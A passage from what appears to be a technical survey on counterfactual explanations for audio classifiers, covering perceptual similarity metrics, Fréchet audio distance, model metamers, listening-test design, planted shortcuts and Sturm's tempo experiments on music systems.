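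Learned measures such as SCOREQ and CDPAM use a network to turn each sound into a list of numbers and compute the distance between the lists. Their training uses people's judgements of sounds.

All of these compare a changed sound with the original and count differences as damage. This suits a codec, which should reproduce a sound as exactly as possible after compressing it, but a counterfactual is supposed to differ from the original. If the woman reads her sentence more slowly, the syllables no longer line up. PESQ can correct a delay but not a slower pace, and STOI will fall even though every word is clear. *Fréchet Audio Distance* (2018) shows the problem for the signal-to-distortion ratio, a close relative of SNR. Twenty people compared pairs of five-second music clips with various distortions. The ratio had a correlation of only 0.39 with their rankings, and it did especially badly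 on changes of speed, lowered pitch and added echo, all of which a listener could name.

Several studies compared such measures with listeners' ratings. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) tested three conventional and three neural codecs. *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, 2025) tested six neural systems on clean speech and on speech with background sounds. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used deliberately altered music. The table gives the correlations without their signs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

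| Measure | Conventional codecs (Lechler) | Neural codecs (Lechler) | Neural codecs, clean speech (Lanzendörfer) | Neural codecs, background sound (Lanzendörfer) | Altered music (Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | – | – | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| PESQ | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.90 | – |
| ViSQOL (speech) | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.59 | – |
| STOI | – | – | 0.89 | 0.77 | – |
| SCOREQ | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
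| CDPAM | – | – | – | – | 0.22 |

Lechler and colleagues found that PESQ undervalued neural codecs, whose output can differ from the original without sounding worse. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla recommend PESQ, but their panels were small, with 11 listeners for clean speech and 17 for the rest, and one of their six systems was much worse than the others, which makes a high correlation easier to get. *Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs* (Mack, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 45 measures and 17 codec settings. SCOREQ correlated best with listeners' ratings, at 0.87, measures that match waveforms were among the weakest, and PESQ was in between at 0.73. PESQ gave nearly the same score to codecs whose ratings differed by about 35 points out of 100.

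The music results are the most relevant here because the alterations included noise, pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%. Liu and colleagues had 200 volunteers judge 18,000 pairs of clips. The volunteers rated how similar each pair sounded and chose which of two altered versions was closer to the original. No existing measure had a correlation above 0.44 with those choices. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the codec ones, since they are based on ranks and cover different sounds, but they suggest that a measure that works for codecs needs to be tested on counterfactuals before it can be trusted there.

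Liu and colleagues trained their own measure, which reached 0.65. Its training brings the original and altered versions of each clip closer together and also uses the settings of each alteration, such as the number of semitones in a pitch shift. A counterfactual search that changes individual samples has no such settings.

Some measures predict how people would rate a recording without comparing it to the original, so they seem better suited to a sound that has been changed on purpose. One of them, UTMOS, had a correlation of 0.82 with listeners' ratings in the study by Mack and colleagues, though it gave nearly constant scores to the best codecs. Another, DNSMOS, had almost no correlation (−0.07) when Lanzendörfer and Grötschla tested it on speech with background sound.

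These predictors are neural networks, so a search can fool them too. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples (2022)* describes small alterations that shift a predictor's scores. Retraining the predictor on altered sounds cut the shifts by more than half but did not remove them. A search that includes such a score in its objective may therefore produce a sound that scores high but is unpleasant to hear, so a different measure, or preferably a person, should judge the result.

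### Comparing whole collections

Fréchet audio distance (FAD), the usual measure for generated sound, compares two collections of recordings. A pretrained network called an encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers. If $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average lists for the real and generated collections, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the numbers vary together, then

$$\mathrm{FAD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

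If each recording is described by a single number, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the real recordings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

FAD can test whether a method's counterfactuals sound real as a group, but it can't assess a single counterfactual. It also doesn't account for which original each one belongs to, so a method that always returned an unrelated real recording would get an excellent FAD even though its recordings would be useless as explanations. *PHALAR* (2026), a paper on measuring how well musical parts fit together, similarly points out that FAD doesn't measure whether an accompaniment, such as a bass line, suits its song.

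The result also depends on the encoder. Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, damaged speech and environmental sounds in controlled ways and measured the response of FAD with six encoders. The scores for four of them are below, where 0 means no response:

| Encoder | Trained to | Noise, muffling and echo | Large shifts in pitch or timbre | Reversed or shuffled time |
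|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | fill in hidden parts of a spectrogram | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| EnCodec | compress sound | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| VGGish | classify sound | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Whisper | transcribe speech | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

An encoder trained to transcribe speech has to ignore noise, so adding static barely increases the FAD computed with Whisper. VGGish, by contrast, makes FAD too sensitive to small changes in pitch. A rise of one semitone, which most listeners would accept as normal variation, scored 0.36 with VGGish and 0.04 with Whisper. Jeong did not run a listening test, so the results show what each encoder responds to but not which one agrees best with people. The choice of encoder could determine whether a counterfactual that slightly raises the pitch of a voice is judged plausible.

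*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* warns that FAD scores aren't comparable between papers that use different encoders or reference collections. It advises readers to give the most weight to a listening test if the paper describes the listeners and the sounds.

### Sounds that match only inside a network

Another way to compare the original and the changed sound is to use the classifier's own features, the numbers that it computes in its inner layers. These reflect only the differences that the classifier can detect, so two sounds with nearly the same features may still sound very different to a person.

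The siren classifier, with its score of $0.2H - 0.1L - 5$, is a simple example of this. Raising the bass by 20 dB and the treble by 10 dB makes the sound far louder and boomier but leaves the score unchanged.

In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a test for real networks. The test uses model metamers, which are synthetic inputs that a network processes in nearly the same way as real ones. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same.

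Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran the test on a larger scale in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. For sound, they used two networks that recognise which of 793 words is in the middle of a two-second clip. They started with white noise and followed the gradient to change it until the network's responses at a chosen stage matched those to a real speech clip. A sound counted as a metamer only if it matched the clip far better than two random clips match each other and the network gave it the same word as the clip. Twenty people then listened to the metamers and typed which of the 793 words they heard.

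People recognised the metamers from early stages, which still resembled the original speech. Recognition fell sharply for metamers from later stages, which sounded like noise, although the networks still recognised the words. The same thing happened with image networks, including some trained without labels.

Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers as well, and the more often other networks recognised a metamer, the more often people did. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, rather than something any good listener would ignore. The researchers can't rule out that individual people have similar peculiarities, since nobody can compute metamers for a human brain. But they found ways of training networks that reduced the problem, so it isn't inherent in recognising speech.

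Adversarial training was one of them, and it helped with sound as well as images. Training against altered waveforms made the metamers more recognisable in four of five cases. Training against alterations to a later representation, modelled on the ear's frequency analysis, helped more. Training with random alterations of the same size did not help. Metamers from the late stages were still harder to recognise than real speech. Among the adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers.

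A counterfactual search can go wrong if its distance term is $\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|$, where $\phi$ gives the features from a late stage of the classifier. The search could then alter anything the classifier ignores without increasing the distance, even if the words became unintelligible. Changing what the classifier responds to, which the search has to do, would increase the distance a lot. A search that starts from a real recording may not drift as far as one that starts from noise, but this distance term would not prevent the drift.

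Early features are safer because a close match there keeps the sound recognisable, though they may add little to a distance between spectrograms. Another option is to measure the change with several networks and require it to be small in all of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried using several networks with images. Matching the late stages of four convolutional networks at once gave recognisable metamers, but matching a set of transformers did not. They tested recognisability with other networks rather than with people, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with sound.

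The same caution applies to FAD. One of the genre classifiers that Kelly and Chockler tested was a version of Whisper. If FAD also used Whisper as its encoder, that classifier's counterfactuals would have a good chance of passing as plausible for the same reason that they changed the classifier's label.

### Tests with listeners

An ABX test is the standard way to find out whether people can hear a change. The listener plays the original (A), the changed version (B) and a copy of one of them (X), and says which one X is. Someone who was guessing would get 15 or more out of 20 trials right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence that the change is audible. A lower score isn't good evidence that the change is inaudible, because a listener who can identify X 60% of the time would reach 15 in only about one test in eight.

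Qin and colleagues asked people about the same clips in three ways, none of them ABX, and the answers depended heavily on the question. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed obvious control questions.

| Question | Unaltered speech | Speech altered with the masking penalty | Speech altered with an older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard alone, does it have any background noise? | 19% said yes | 23% | 66% |
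| Heard with the original, are the two identical? | 85% said yes | 76% | 24% |
| Which of the two is the original? | 50% by guessing | 66% picked correctly | 82% |

Listeners could not reliably tell clips with masked changes from clean speech when each clip was played alone, since the gap between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. They detected the changes more often than chance when they could compare a clip with the original. They also reported a difference 15% of the time when the two clips were identical, so a study without identical pairs would overstate how audible the change was. In a second round with much noisier altered clips, only 6% heard noise in clean speech, probably because they now had something worse to compare it with.

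For a counterfactual explanation, the ABX result should be clearly above chance, and the recording should pass when people hear it alone.

To judge whether a changed sound seems real, researchers need listeners to rate it. They usually use a format called MUSHRA, in which listeners hear several versions of a clip and rate each from 0 to 100 against the original. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and an "anchor", which the researchers have made clearly worse. They can leave out the answers of anyone who repeatedly rates the anchor above the hidden original, because that person isn't listening properly. Lechler and colleagues found that the listeners don't need to be experts. Expert ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with ratings from the recruitment site Prolific and about 0.9 with those from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Results were stable with around 15 answers per sound on Prolific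 and 25 on Mechanical Turk. Lechler and colleagues advise against asking untrained listeners to compare more than six versions at once, and recommend an anchor with the same kind of flaw as the sounds under test.

In this form, MUSHRA would give a counterfactual a lower rating for differing from the original. A better version would have listeners rate how much each clip sounds like an unedited recording, and would hide among the clips a real recording with the new label, such as the same woman reading the sentence sadly. It should also include the original processed by the same software without any edit. If that clip also gets a low rating, the problem comes from the software rather than the change. A successful counterfactual would be rated close to the real sad recording, not merely above the anchor.

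Software can partly check whether everything else is still there. For melodies, *Audio-to-Audio via Diffusion Warm Initialization* (2026) compares the sets of pitches in two recordings using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared pitches divided by the number that occur in either. If the original uses C, E, G and A, and the new version uses C, E, G and B, they share three pitches out of five, so the distance is 0.4. The measure ignores order, so a tune with its notes reversed would be at distance zero from the original.

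For speech, a recogniser can check whether the words are preserved, and Zhang and Lim used a network to check whether their synthetic voices preserved the speaker's identity. But a failed check doesn't prove that a listener would notice a change in the words or speaker. Adolfi and colleagues found that speech recognisers match people closely on speech played backwards in short pieces, but that all of them failed on one kind of distorted speech that people could still make out. It is more reliable to ask people to write down the words or say whether two clips have the same speaker. For the speaker question, the study should include pairs of unedited clips, because people also make mistakes about real voices.

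The remaining question for listeners is which label they would give the changed sound. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) puts such questions in a good order. Twenty-five people heard each sound, which a speech recogniser had transcribed as a chosen phrase. They were asked first whether they noticed anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words, and last which of eight phrases it was. For five of the six sounds, only one or two people picked the phrase that the recogniser had reported, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing.

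Listeners' labels for a counterfactual are useful whether or not they match the classifier's. Suppose an edit changes the classifier's label from "calm" to "sad". If listeners also call the edited sound "sad", the edit changed something that they and the classifier both associate with sadness. If they still call it "calm", the classifier has responded to something that doesn't affect their judgement, and the sound is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition. Listeners shouldn't hear the original first, since they might repeat their earlier answer. They should also label some real recordings, because people often disagree about emotions and genres. If only 70% of them call a real sad recording "sad", 65% is a good result for a counterfactual.

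## When a changed label shows that a model relies on a feature

Suppose someone slows down a recording of a voice, listeners accept the result as natural, and a classifier changes its label from "calm" to "sad". The obvious conclusion is that the classifier relies on the speed of speech. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The classifier gives the two recordings different labels.
2. The two recordings differ only in speed.
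3. So the classifier relies on speed.

A changed label is good evidence that a model relies on a feature, if "relies on" has a narrow meaning. A trained classifier normally returns the same label for the same input, so a difference in label must come from a difference in the input. If two versions of a clip get different labels and differ only in speed, then speed decided the label of that clip.

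Anyone can check the first premise by running the classifier, but the second is much harder to establish. People also tend to conclude more than the argument supports, for example that speed matters for sad voices in general, or that speed is the only reason for the label.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Kelly and Chockler defend something like the second premise for single frequencies. In a real instrument, a fundamental and its overtones arise together, so a player can't change just one of them, but a program can change one frequency in a recording without altering the rest. This is correct, but it supports only explanations such as "frequency number 13,200 was stronger". A feature that people have a word for usually covers many numbers in the recording. Slowing a voice, for example, lengthens the vowels, consonants and pauses, and any of these could have changed the label.

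To find out which part of slower speech changed the label, a researcher could lengthen only the pauses, then only the words. If the label changes with the pauses alone, "speed" is the wrong description of the cause. If it changes only when both are longer, the classifier responds to the combination.

Which features a model seems to rely on can depend on whether an edit removes one feature or several. In *UNMASK*, a study of text classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested ten features that might lead a network to call a comment toxic, such as words for particular religions or ethnic groups. When their edits removed all the suspect features in a comment together, all ten seemed to matter. When an edit had to remove one feature and keep the others, one of the ten no longer seemed to matter for one of the two networks. They also concede that no edit can hold every other property of the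 input fixed.

Editing software leaves traces in a recording, and the classifier may respond to those instead of the feature. The best way to check is with a control edit, which alters the recording about as much as the original edit but leaves the feature unchanged. For the slowed voice, the researcher could slow the clip by 10% and then restore the original speed with the same software. If the classifier still labels the restored clip "sad", traces from the software probably changed the label.

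The single-frequency edits from Kelly and Chockler need this kind of control. Their tool altered the frequencies it had ranked most important, and they take the small number of alterations needed as evidence that the ranking was accurate. They report no comparison with random frequencies in the main text. Strengthening a single frequency adds a steady tone to the whole clip, and tones at many other frequencies might have changed the label just as often. If so, the models would be fragile, and the ranking would explain little about their decisions.

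Random edits are a weak control for a gradient search, though, because the search nearly always changes more labels than random noise of the same size. A stricter test is to repeat the search with the same size limit but prevent it from changing the feature. Suppose a search restricted to the pauses changes the label of 40 clips out of 50. If a search that must leave the pauses alone changes 38, the pauses matter no more to the model's label than the rest of the clip. If it changes only 5, the pauses probably do matter more.

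### From one clip to a whole class

An edit that works on only 5% of the clips in a class can still work on a single clip picked at random, and someone looking for a striking example will find one. Thirty successes on thirty random clips are much better evidence, because even an edit that worked on 90% of clips would succeed on all thirty only about 4% of the time.

Showing that a model relies on a feature requires repeating the same edit across clips. A counterfactual search on thirty clips produces thirty different edits, and knowing that each one changed a label doesn't show what they have in common. Researchers have to propose a feature, such as longer pauses, and then apply that one change to clips they didn't use to propose it.

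Ravuru and Srivastava did this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" goes with contradictions, but a trained network may or may not make use of that. For each suspicious pattern, a language model rewrote many examples to remove the pattern and keep the relationship between the sentences. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the correct label still applied. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label. The researchers then averaged the change in the probability of the label $y$ that the pattern predicts:

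$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[\,p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)\,\bigr]$$

A model counted as using a pattern if removing the pattern lowered the label's probability by more than a set margin and the drop was statistically significant. Of ten patterns that predicted the label in the data, the network BERT used nine and a similar network, RoBERTa, used six. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold, but neither network used it. A strong correlation between a pattern and a label in the training data therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on the pattern.

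The same procedure found nothing when applied to reviews, where words of praise predict a positive label because the label measures praise. The rewrites removed particular words but kept the opinion, and the average probability fell by less than 0.01. They also serve as control edits, since the small drop suggests that rewriting alone barely disturbs the network. The result comes from one type of network, trained once on each collection of reviews.

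The method would need two changes for sound. A program can confirm that a word is missing from a sentence, but a sound detector or a listener would have to confirm that a cough is missing from a recording. And because an average probability can fall without any label changing, a study of counterfactuals should also count the changed labels.

### Several true explanations of one label

Slowing the voice, lowering its pitch or making it quieter might each change the label to "sad". *Why Here and Not There?* (2022) calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event, and says it is unclear which explanations, or how many, a user should see. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, found that many photographs have more than one explanation for the label a classifier gives them.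 Kelly and Chockler think most sounds also have several sufficient subsets.

The classifier can still rely on speed while also relying on pitch and loudness, but one counterfactual is not enough to show that speed is *the* reason for the label. A feature's absence from the smallest change is also poor evidence that the model ignores that feature. The siren classifier computes its score from both bass and treble, yet the change with the smallest sum of absolute values raised the treble by 5 dB and left the bass unchanged.

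The smallest change may be the wrong one to look at when someone wants to challenge a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a larger change can be good grounds for a challenge if it varies a feature that the decision should not depend on and the dependence is robust. For example, software might reject a job applicant after a recorded interview, and the smallest change that gets the applicant accepted might be speaking slightly faster. If a different accent would also get the applicant accepted, the applicant has a much stronger complaint, however large that change is.

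Searching for several different counterfactuals can reveal faults that a single one would miss. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* does this for images with a method called the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE). After SCE finds one counterfactual, it locks the changes it made, so the next search has to change something else. For a network that labels people in photographs as blond or not, one counterfactual darkened the hair and another altered how masculine or feminine the face looked. The second exposed a fault in the network, since its label for hair color should not depend on how masculine or feminine a face looks.

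The paper also argues against insisting on the smallest change. If a face is close to the border between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to unrelated pixels may change its label, but a clear change to the mouth explains more. SCE usually found only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image, so even a varied set isn't a complete list of the features the network uses.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

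Researchers can't tell whether an explanation is correct unless they know what the model relies on, so they plant a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the classifier was meant to learn. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss shortcuts because, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the test data often contain the same misleading correlation as the training data, so a model that has learned the shortcut scores well.

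In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added a cough at a random point in every "happy" utterance in a collection of acted emotional speech. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random happy clip above a random clip of another kind, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC for "happy" was 0.761 for a model trained on the original speech and 0.943 for one trained with the coughs.

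They then tried to find the coughs with an explainer similar to LIME. It silences random groups of 100-millisecond segments, then uses a simpler model to estimate how much each segment affects the classifier's score.

The explainer's AUC averaged 0.92, meaning that it ranked a segment inside the cough above one outside it about 92% of the time.

Bolaños and colleagues report using only this explainer on the coughs. They had compared six explainers on other tasks, such as finding a spoken word or a kick drum. The six combined three kinds of simpler model with two fillings, silence and noise. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the best simpler model on every task. Noise was the better filling for drums, and silence was better for speech, music and dogs. It is not known whether the other five explainers would have found the coughs.

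In one example clip, the model trained without coughs also gave the cough some importance, probably because coughs were rare in its training data. An explainer that highlights a cough therefore does not prove that the model learned a shortcut. Comparing the two models gives better evidence, and a comparison with a third model, trained with coughs spread evenly over all the emotions, would be better still. That model's training data would include coughs, but they would not help it predict the emotion.

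In the other study, *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026), the shortcuts were sounds that naturally accompany the target sound, such as laughter with applause. The researchers trained one classifier on applause recordings that all contained laughter and another on applause without it, and did the same for four more pairs of sounds. An explainer picked out the most important tenth of each clip, and six audio-language models described that part. A language model then condensed the descriptions into a few concepts, and the researchers kept those that at least three of the six models agreed on.

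The scores below average the classifier's success on the target sound and on everything else.

| Target and companion | Trained with companion: tested with / without it | Trained without companion: tested with / without it | Companion named in the concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 | yes, "laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 | yes, "male speech" |
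| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 | yes, "speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 | only "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 | no |

The researchers counted a shortcut as learned if a classifier trained with the companion sound did significantly worse without it. By that rule, the classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the concepts clearly identified three of those. The fourth, wind, appeared as "continuous sound", which someone could still identify as wind by listening to the clips. The dog classifier hadn't learned to use the clock, and the concepts correctly left it out.

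The rule compares different recordings, some with the companion sound and some without, so it isn't a clean counterfactual comparison. The bird classifier trained without wind also scored 0.083 higher on the windy clips, so nearly half of the 0.176 gap for the bird classifier trained with wind may come from the windy clips being easier. The liquid classifier doesn't have this problem, because the version trained without speech scored the same on both sets of clips.

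### What a test of counterfactual search would look like

Both studies silence parts of a clip and measure importance. They don't test counterfactual search, because neither looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Counterfactual search has been tested on images, and the results give reason for caution.

In one test from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, a network was meant to judge the brightness of a small square but had learned to judge the background, because the two were correlated in training. DiME, the diffusion method described earlier, changed the label of 32% of the images, but by the paper's measure none of those counterfactuals did so by changing the background. They were valid but did not reveal the shortcut. SCE changed the label of every image by changing the background.

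In another test, a copyright tag in the corner of a photograph was correlated with smiling faces. DiME changed 88.5% of the labels, but only 12.4% of those changes also worked on a retrained copy of the network. SCE changed 94% of the labels, and 100% of those changes worked on the retrained copy. The paper then simulated an expert who used the counterfactuals to correct the training data. Errors on photographs without the correlation between tag and smile fell by 70% with SCE and by 3% with DiME. Delzer and Bender later compared several ways of repairing image networks and found retraining on counterfactuals the most consistently effective. Bender is an author of both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

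The coughs would make a good audio version, because the researchers added them to existing recordings. Each happy clip $x$ is the original speech plus a known cough $c$, so $x - c$ is a perfect edit that removes the cough and nothing else. The test could go as follows:

1. Train three models, with coughs only in the happy clips, with coughs in all emotions equally, and with no coughs.
2. Run each model on $x$ and on $x - c$. Keep the clips where removing the cough changes the first model's label.
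3. Run the counterfactual search on those clips, without telling it about coughs.
4. Measure how much of the change falls within the cough.
5. Ask listeners what differs between the two sounds.

For step 4, let $C$ be the samples during which the cough sounds. The share of the change's energy that falls there is

$$\frac{\sum_{n \in C} (x'_n - x_n)^2}{\sum_{n} (x'_n - x_n)^2}$$

If a half-second cough in a four-second clip contains 60% of the change, that is 4.8 times the 12.5% it would contain if the change were spread evenly. With the second model, the cough's share should be much closer to 12.5%.

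A high share isn't enough, because a search could change the label by adding a faint pattern on top of the cough while leaving the cough perfectly audible. Step 5 would detect this. Since step 2 has already established that the model responds to coughs, a low share would show that the search found an easier way to change the label, as DiME apparently did with the squares.

Coughs are also an easy case because they are loud and brief. A faint hum throughout the happy clips, or the echo of a particular room, would be a fairer test of methods meant to find things people overlook.

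### Adversarial examples as an answer key

Praher and colleagues knew what had changed the singing detector's answers because they had made the tiny alterations themselves. Yet the three blocks that LIME ranked highest often left out the parts of the alteration that mattered.

Because three blocks out of twenty may seem too strict a limit, they also tried keeping the alteration in every block that LIME had identified as favouring the new label. This changed the label in 44% to 91% of cases, depending on the type of attack and the direction of the change. Keeping the same number of blocks, but choosing those with the largest alterations, changed the label in 55% to 99% of cases and did better in all four settings, so LIME had missed some of the blocks that mattered.

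LIME's fidelity score measures how well its simple model imitates the classifier on altered versions of the clip. Among excerpts where a single block had caused the new label, the score averaged only slightly higher when LIME picked the right block than when it picked a wrong one, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. A user couldn't have used the score to tell good explanations from bad ones.

Bolaños and colleagues found a similar problem with a popular measure of faithfulness, the drop in the classifier's score after silencing the segments that an explanation ranks highest. On the drum recordings, the method that did best on this measure was the worst at locating the drum. A large effect on the score, like a changed label, doesn't guarantee that an explanation has identified the right feature.

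### Heatmaps that move while the label stays

Explanations can also change while the label stays the same. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) studied three networks that had to tell real songs from computer-generated ones. They altered 100 recordings from a collection of both kinds, searching for a change that would make the heatmap as different as possible. The search penalized exceeding the masking threshold and changing the label. Two common kinds of heatmap changed substantially while the networks gave the same labels.

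The changes were meant to be inaudible, but the study reports no listening test, and its computed measures give conflicting results. ViSQOL gave median scores of at least 4.15 out of 5. PEAQ, a standard measure for music, runs from 0 (imperceptible) through −2 ("slightly annoying") to −4 (very annoying). Its medians were −0.41 for VGGish, an older convolutional network, and −2.00 and −2.55 for the other two networks. The evidence that the changes were inaudible is therefore good for VGGish and doubtful for the other two. Dense rock and electronic music was easier to manipulate than sparse classical recordings, which have less sound to hide a change.

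A toy classifier with one input shows how a heatmap can move this way. Let the score be

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

and let the label change when the score reaches 1. At $x = 0$ the slope is 11, so a heatmap based on slopes would report that raising the input strongly raises the score. At $x = 0.00314$ the slope is −9, and the heatmap would report the opposite, although the score has hardly moved.

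The smallest counterfactual is almost the same for both starting points, because the label changes only when $x$ gets close to 1. For any classifier, shifting a recording by a distance $\delta$ changes its distance to the nearest sound with another label by at most $\delta$. An attacker also can't fake a counterfactual's new label, because running the classifier would reveal the real one.

But a slight alteration to the recording can still completely change the content of the nearest counterfactual. If slowing the voice and lowering its pitch are almost equally small changes, the alteration can switch which one is smaller. The guarantee also covers only the true smallest change, which a search may not find. In the toy example, a search that takes tiny steps uphill gets stuck at a score of about 0.012 from either starting point. This failure is easy to notice because the label hasn't changed.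 SCE deals with the problem by following the slopes of a smoother copy of the network. Without the smoothing, it changed only 2% of the labels in the squares test.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, turned this weakness into an attack on models that use tables of data. They trained networks so that a standard search would get stuck far from the original unless someone first shifted the original by a small secret amount. In data on crime in American communities, the search from Wachter and colleagues returned counterfactuals at an average distance of 35.3 for one group. With the secret shift, the average was 1.8, still measured from the unshifted original, so the first search had missed counterfactuals about 20 times closer. An auditor would have seen two groups of communities facing equally large changes, although a much smaller change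 could have altered the label for one of them.

This attack needs control over the model's training, whereas Kitłowski and colleagues only altered recordings. No one seems to have tried either kind of attack on audio counterfactuals. Results on tabular data suggest that sound would be vulnerable, because the attack worked better with 99 features than with 7, and even a short voice clip has tens of thousands of samples. The weaker attack on 7 features is another argument for searching among a few named edits.

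Adding random noise to the starting point helped most. It cut the attacker's advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2, though the manipulated model was also less accurate in that test. A researcher can easily take the same precaution with sound by adding several different faint noises to a recording, running the search from each version, applying the resulting edits to the original clip and keeping those that change its label. If they all slow the voice down, the explanation doesn't depend on the exact starting point. If one slows the voice and another adds a hiss, both are true counterfactuals, and showing only one would mislead.

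## What changed sounds have shown about the features models use

Most of what researchers know about the features audio models use comes from testing changes they chose. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model responds to silence removes the silence from thousands of recordings and counts the wrong answers. Such a test shows whether an effect holds across a collection, but it doesn't explain the label of any one recording, and it can only find what the researcher thought to look for. Only one of the studies below, on the tempo of dance music, searched for the smallest change that would alter each label.

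### Music systems that relied on tempo and inaudible sound

Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, used two experiments to test whether three leading music systems owed their high scores to irrelevant characteristics of the recordings. He defines a "horse" as a system that appears capable of "a remarkable human feat" but works by using such characteristics (he repeats the definition in a forum post, *On horses in MIR*). The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Controlled tests showed that he was responding to involuntary cues from the people asking the questions.

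An irrelevant transformation can show that a system is a horse. Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues (2014), in *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, set two conditions for such a transformation. A person who would give the original a certain tag must give the changed version the same tag, and the changed recordings as a group must stay statistically similar to the originals, so that unusual input can't explain a wrong answer. They tested three systems that decide whether a piece of music contains singing. To change the recordings, they divided the sound into 96 frequency bands and turned down a random selection of them by up to 20 dB, much as an equaliser would.

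Whenever a system gave the right answer, the researchers tried another random filter on that piece, until the system's overall score was no better than chance. They also did the reverse, filtering the pieces a system had got wrong, which raised the average F-score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) to between 0.89 and 1.0. Filtering could therefore make the same system score no better than chance or almost perfectly on music that a listener would consider the same.

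This result is less damning than it sounds because the experiment made repeated attempts to change each answer. If each random filter had a 10% chance of changing an answer, ten attempts would change $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of the answers. The experiment shows that small changes to the sound can change the labels of many pieces, but it doesn't identify the feature the systems used.

Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, did identify such a feature. He studied a deep network that sorted recordings into seven ballroom dances and labelled 190 of 206 test recordings correctly. For each correct one, he changed the tempo in steps of 1%, keeping the pitch the same, until the label changed. This is a search for a smallest change, although it varies only the tempo and can't find changes finer than its steps. As in the experiment that Kereliuk and colleagues recalled, changes of at most 6% were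 enough to reduce the network's accuracy to that of random guessing. A 5% change makes a 30-second clip only 1.5 seconds longer or shorter. Speeding up the cha cha recordings by an average of just 3.7 beats per minute made the network label most of them "tango".

Sturm repeated the search with pitch instead of tempo. Shifts of up to 16% in either direction had little effect, even though this search allowed more attempts per recording, so the number of attempts can't explain the tempo result. Pitch is an imperfect control, because the network's input was designed to leave out most pitch information, and the network could still have been reacting to traces of the tempo-changing software.

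A further experiment makes that unlikely. Sturm created 200 recordings of only evenly spaced noise bursts, without using any such software, and the network confidently assigned them to different dances according to how fast the bursts came. Making every third burst louder, as in a waltz, did not make the network clearly favor "waltz". He could also get the network to label every cha cha recording in the test set "rumba" by changing its tempo to about 96 beats per minute, or "tango" by changing it to about 130.

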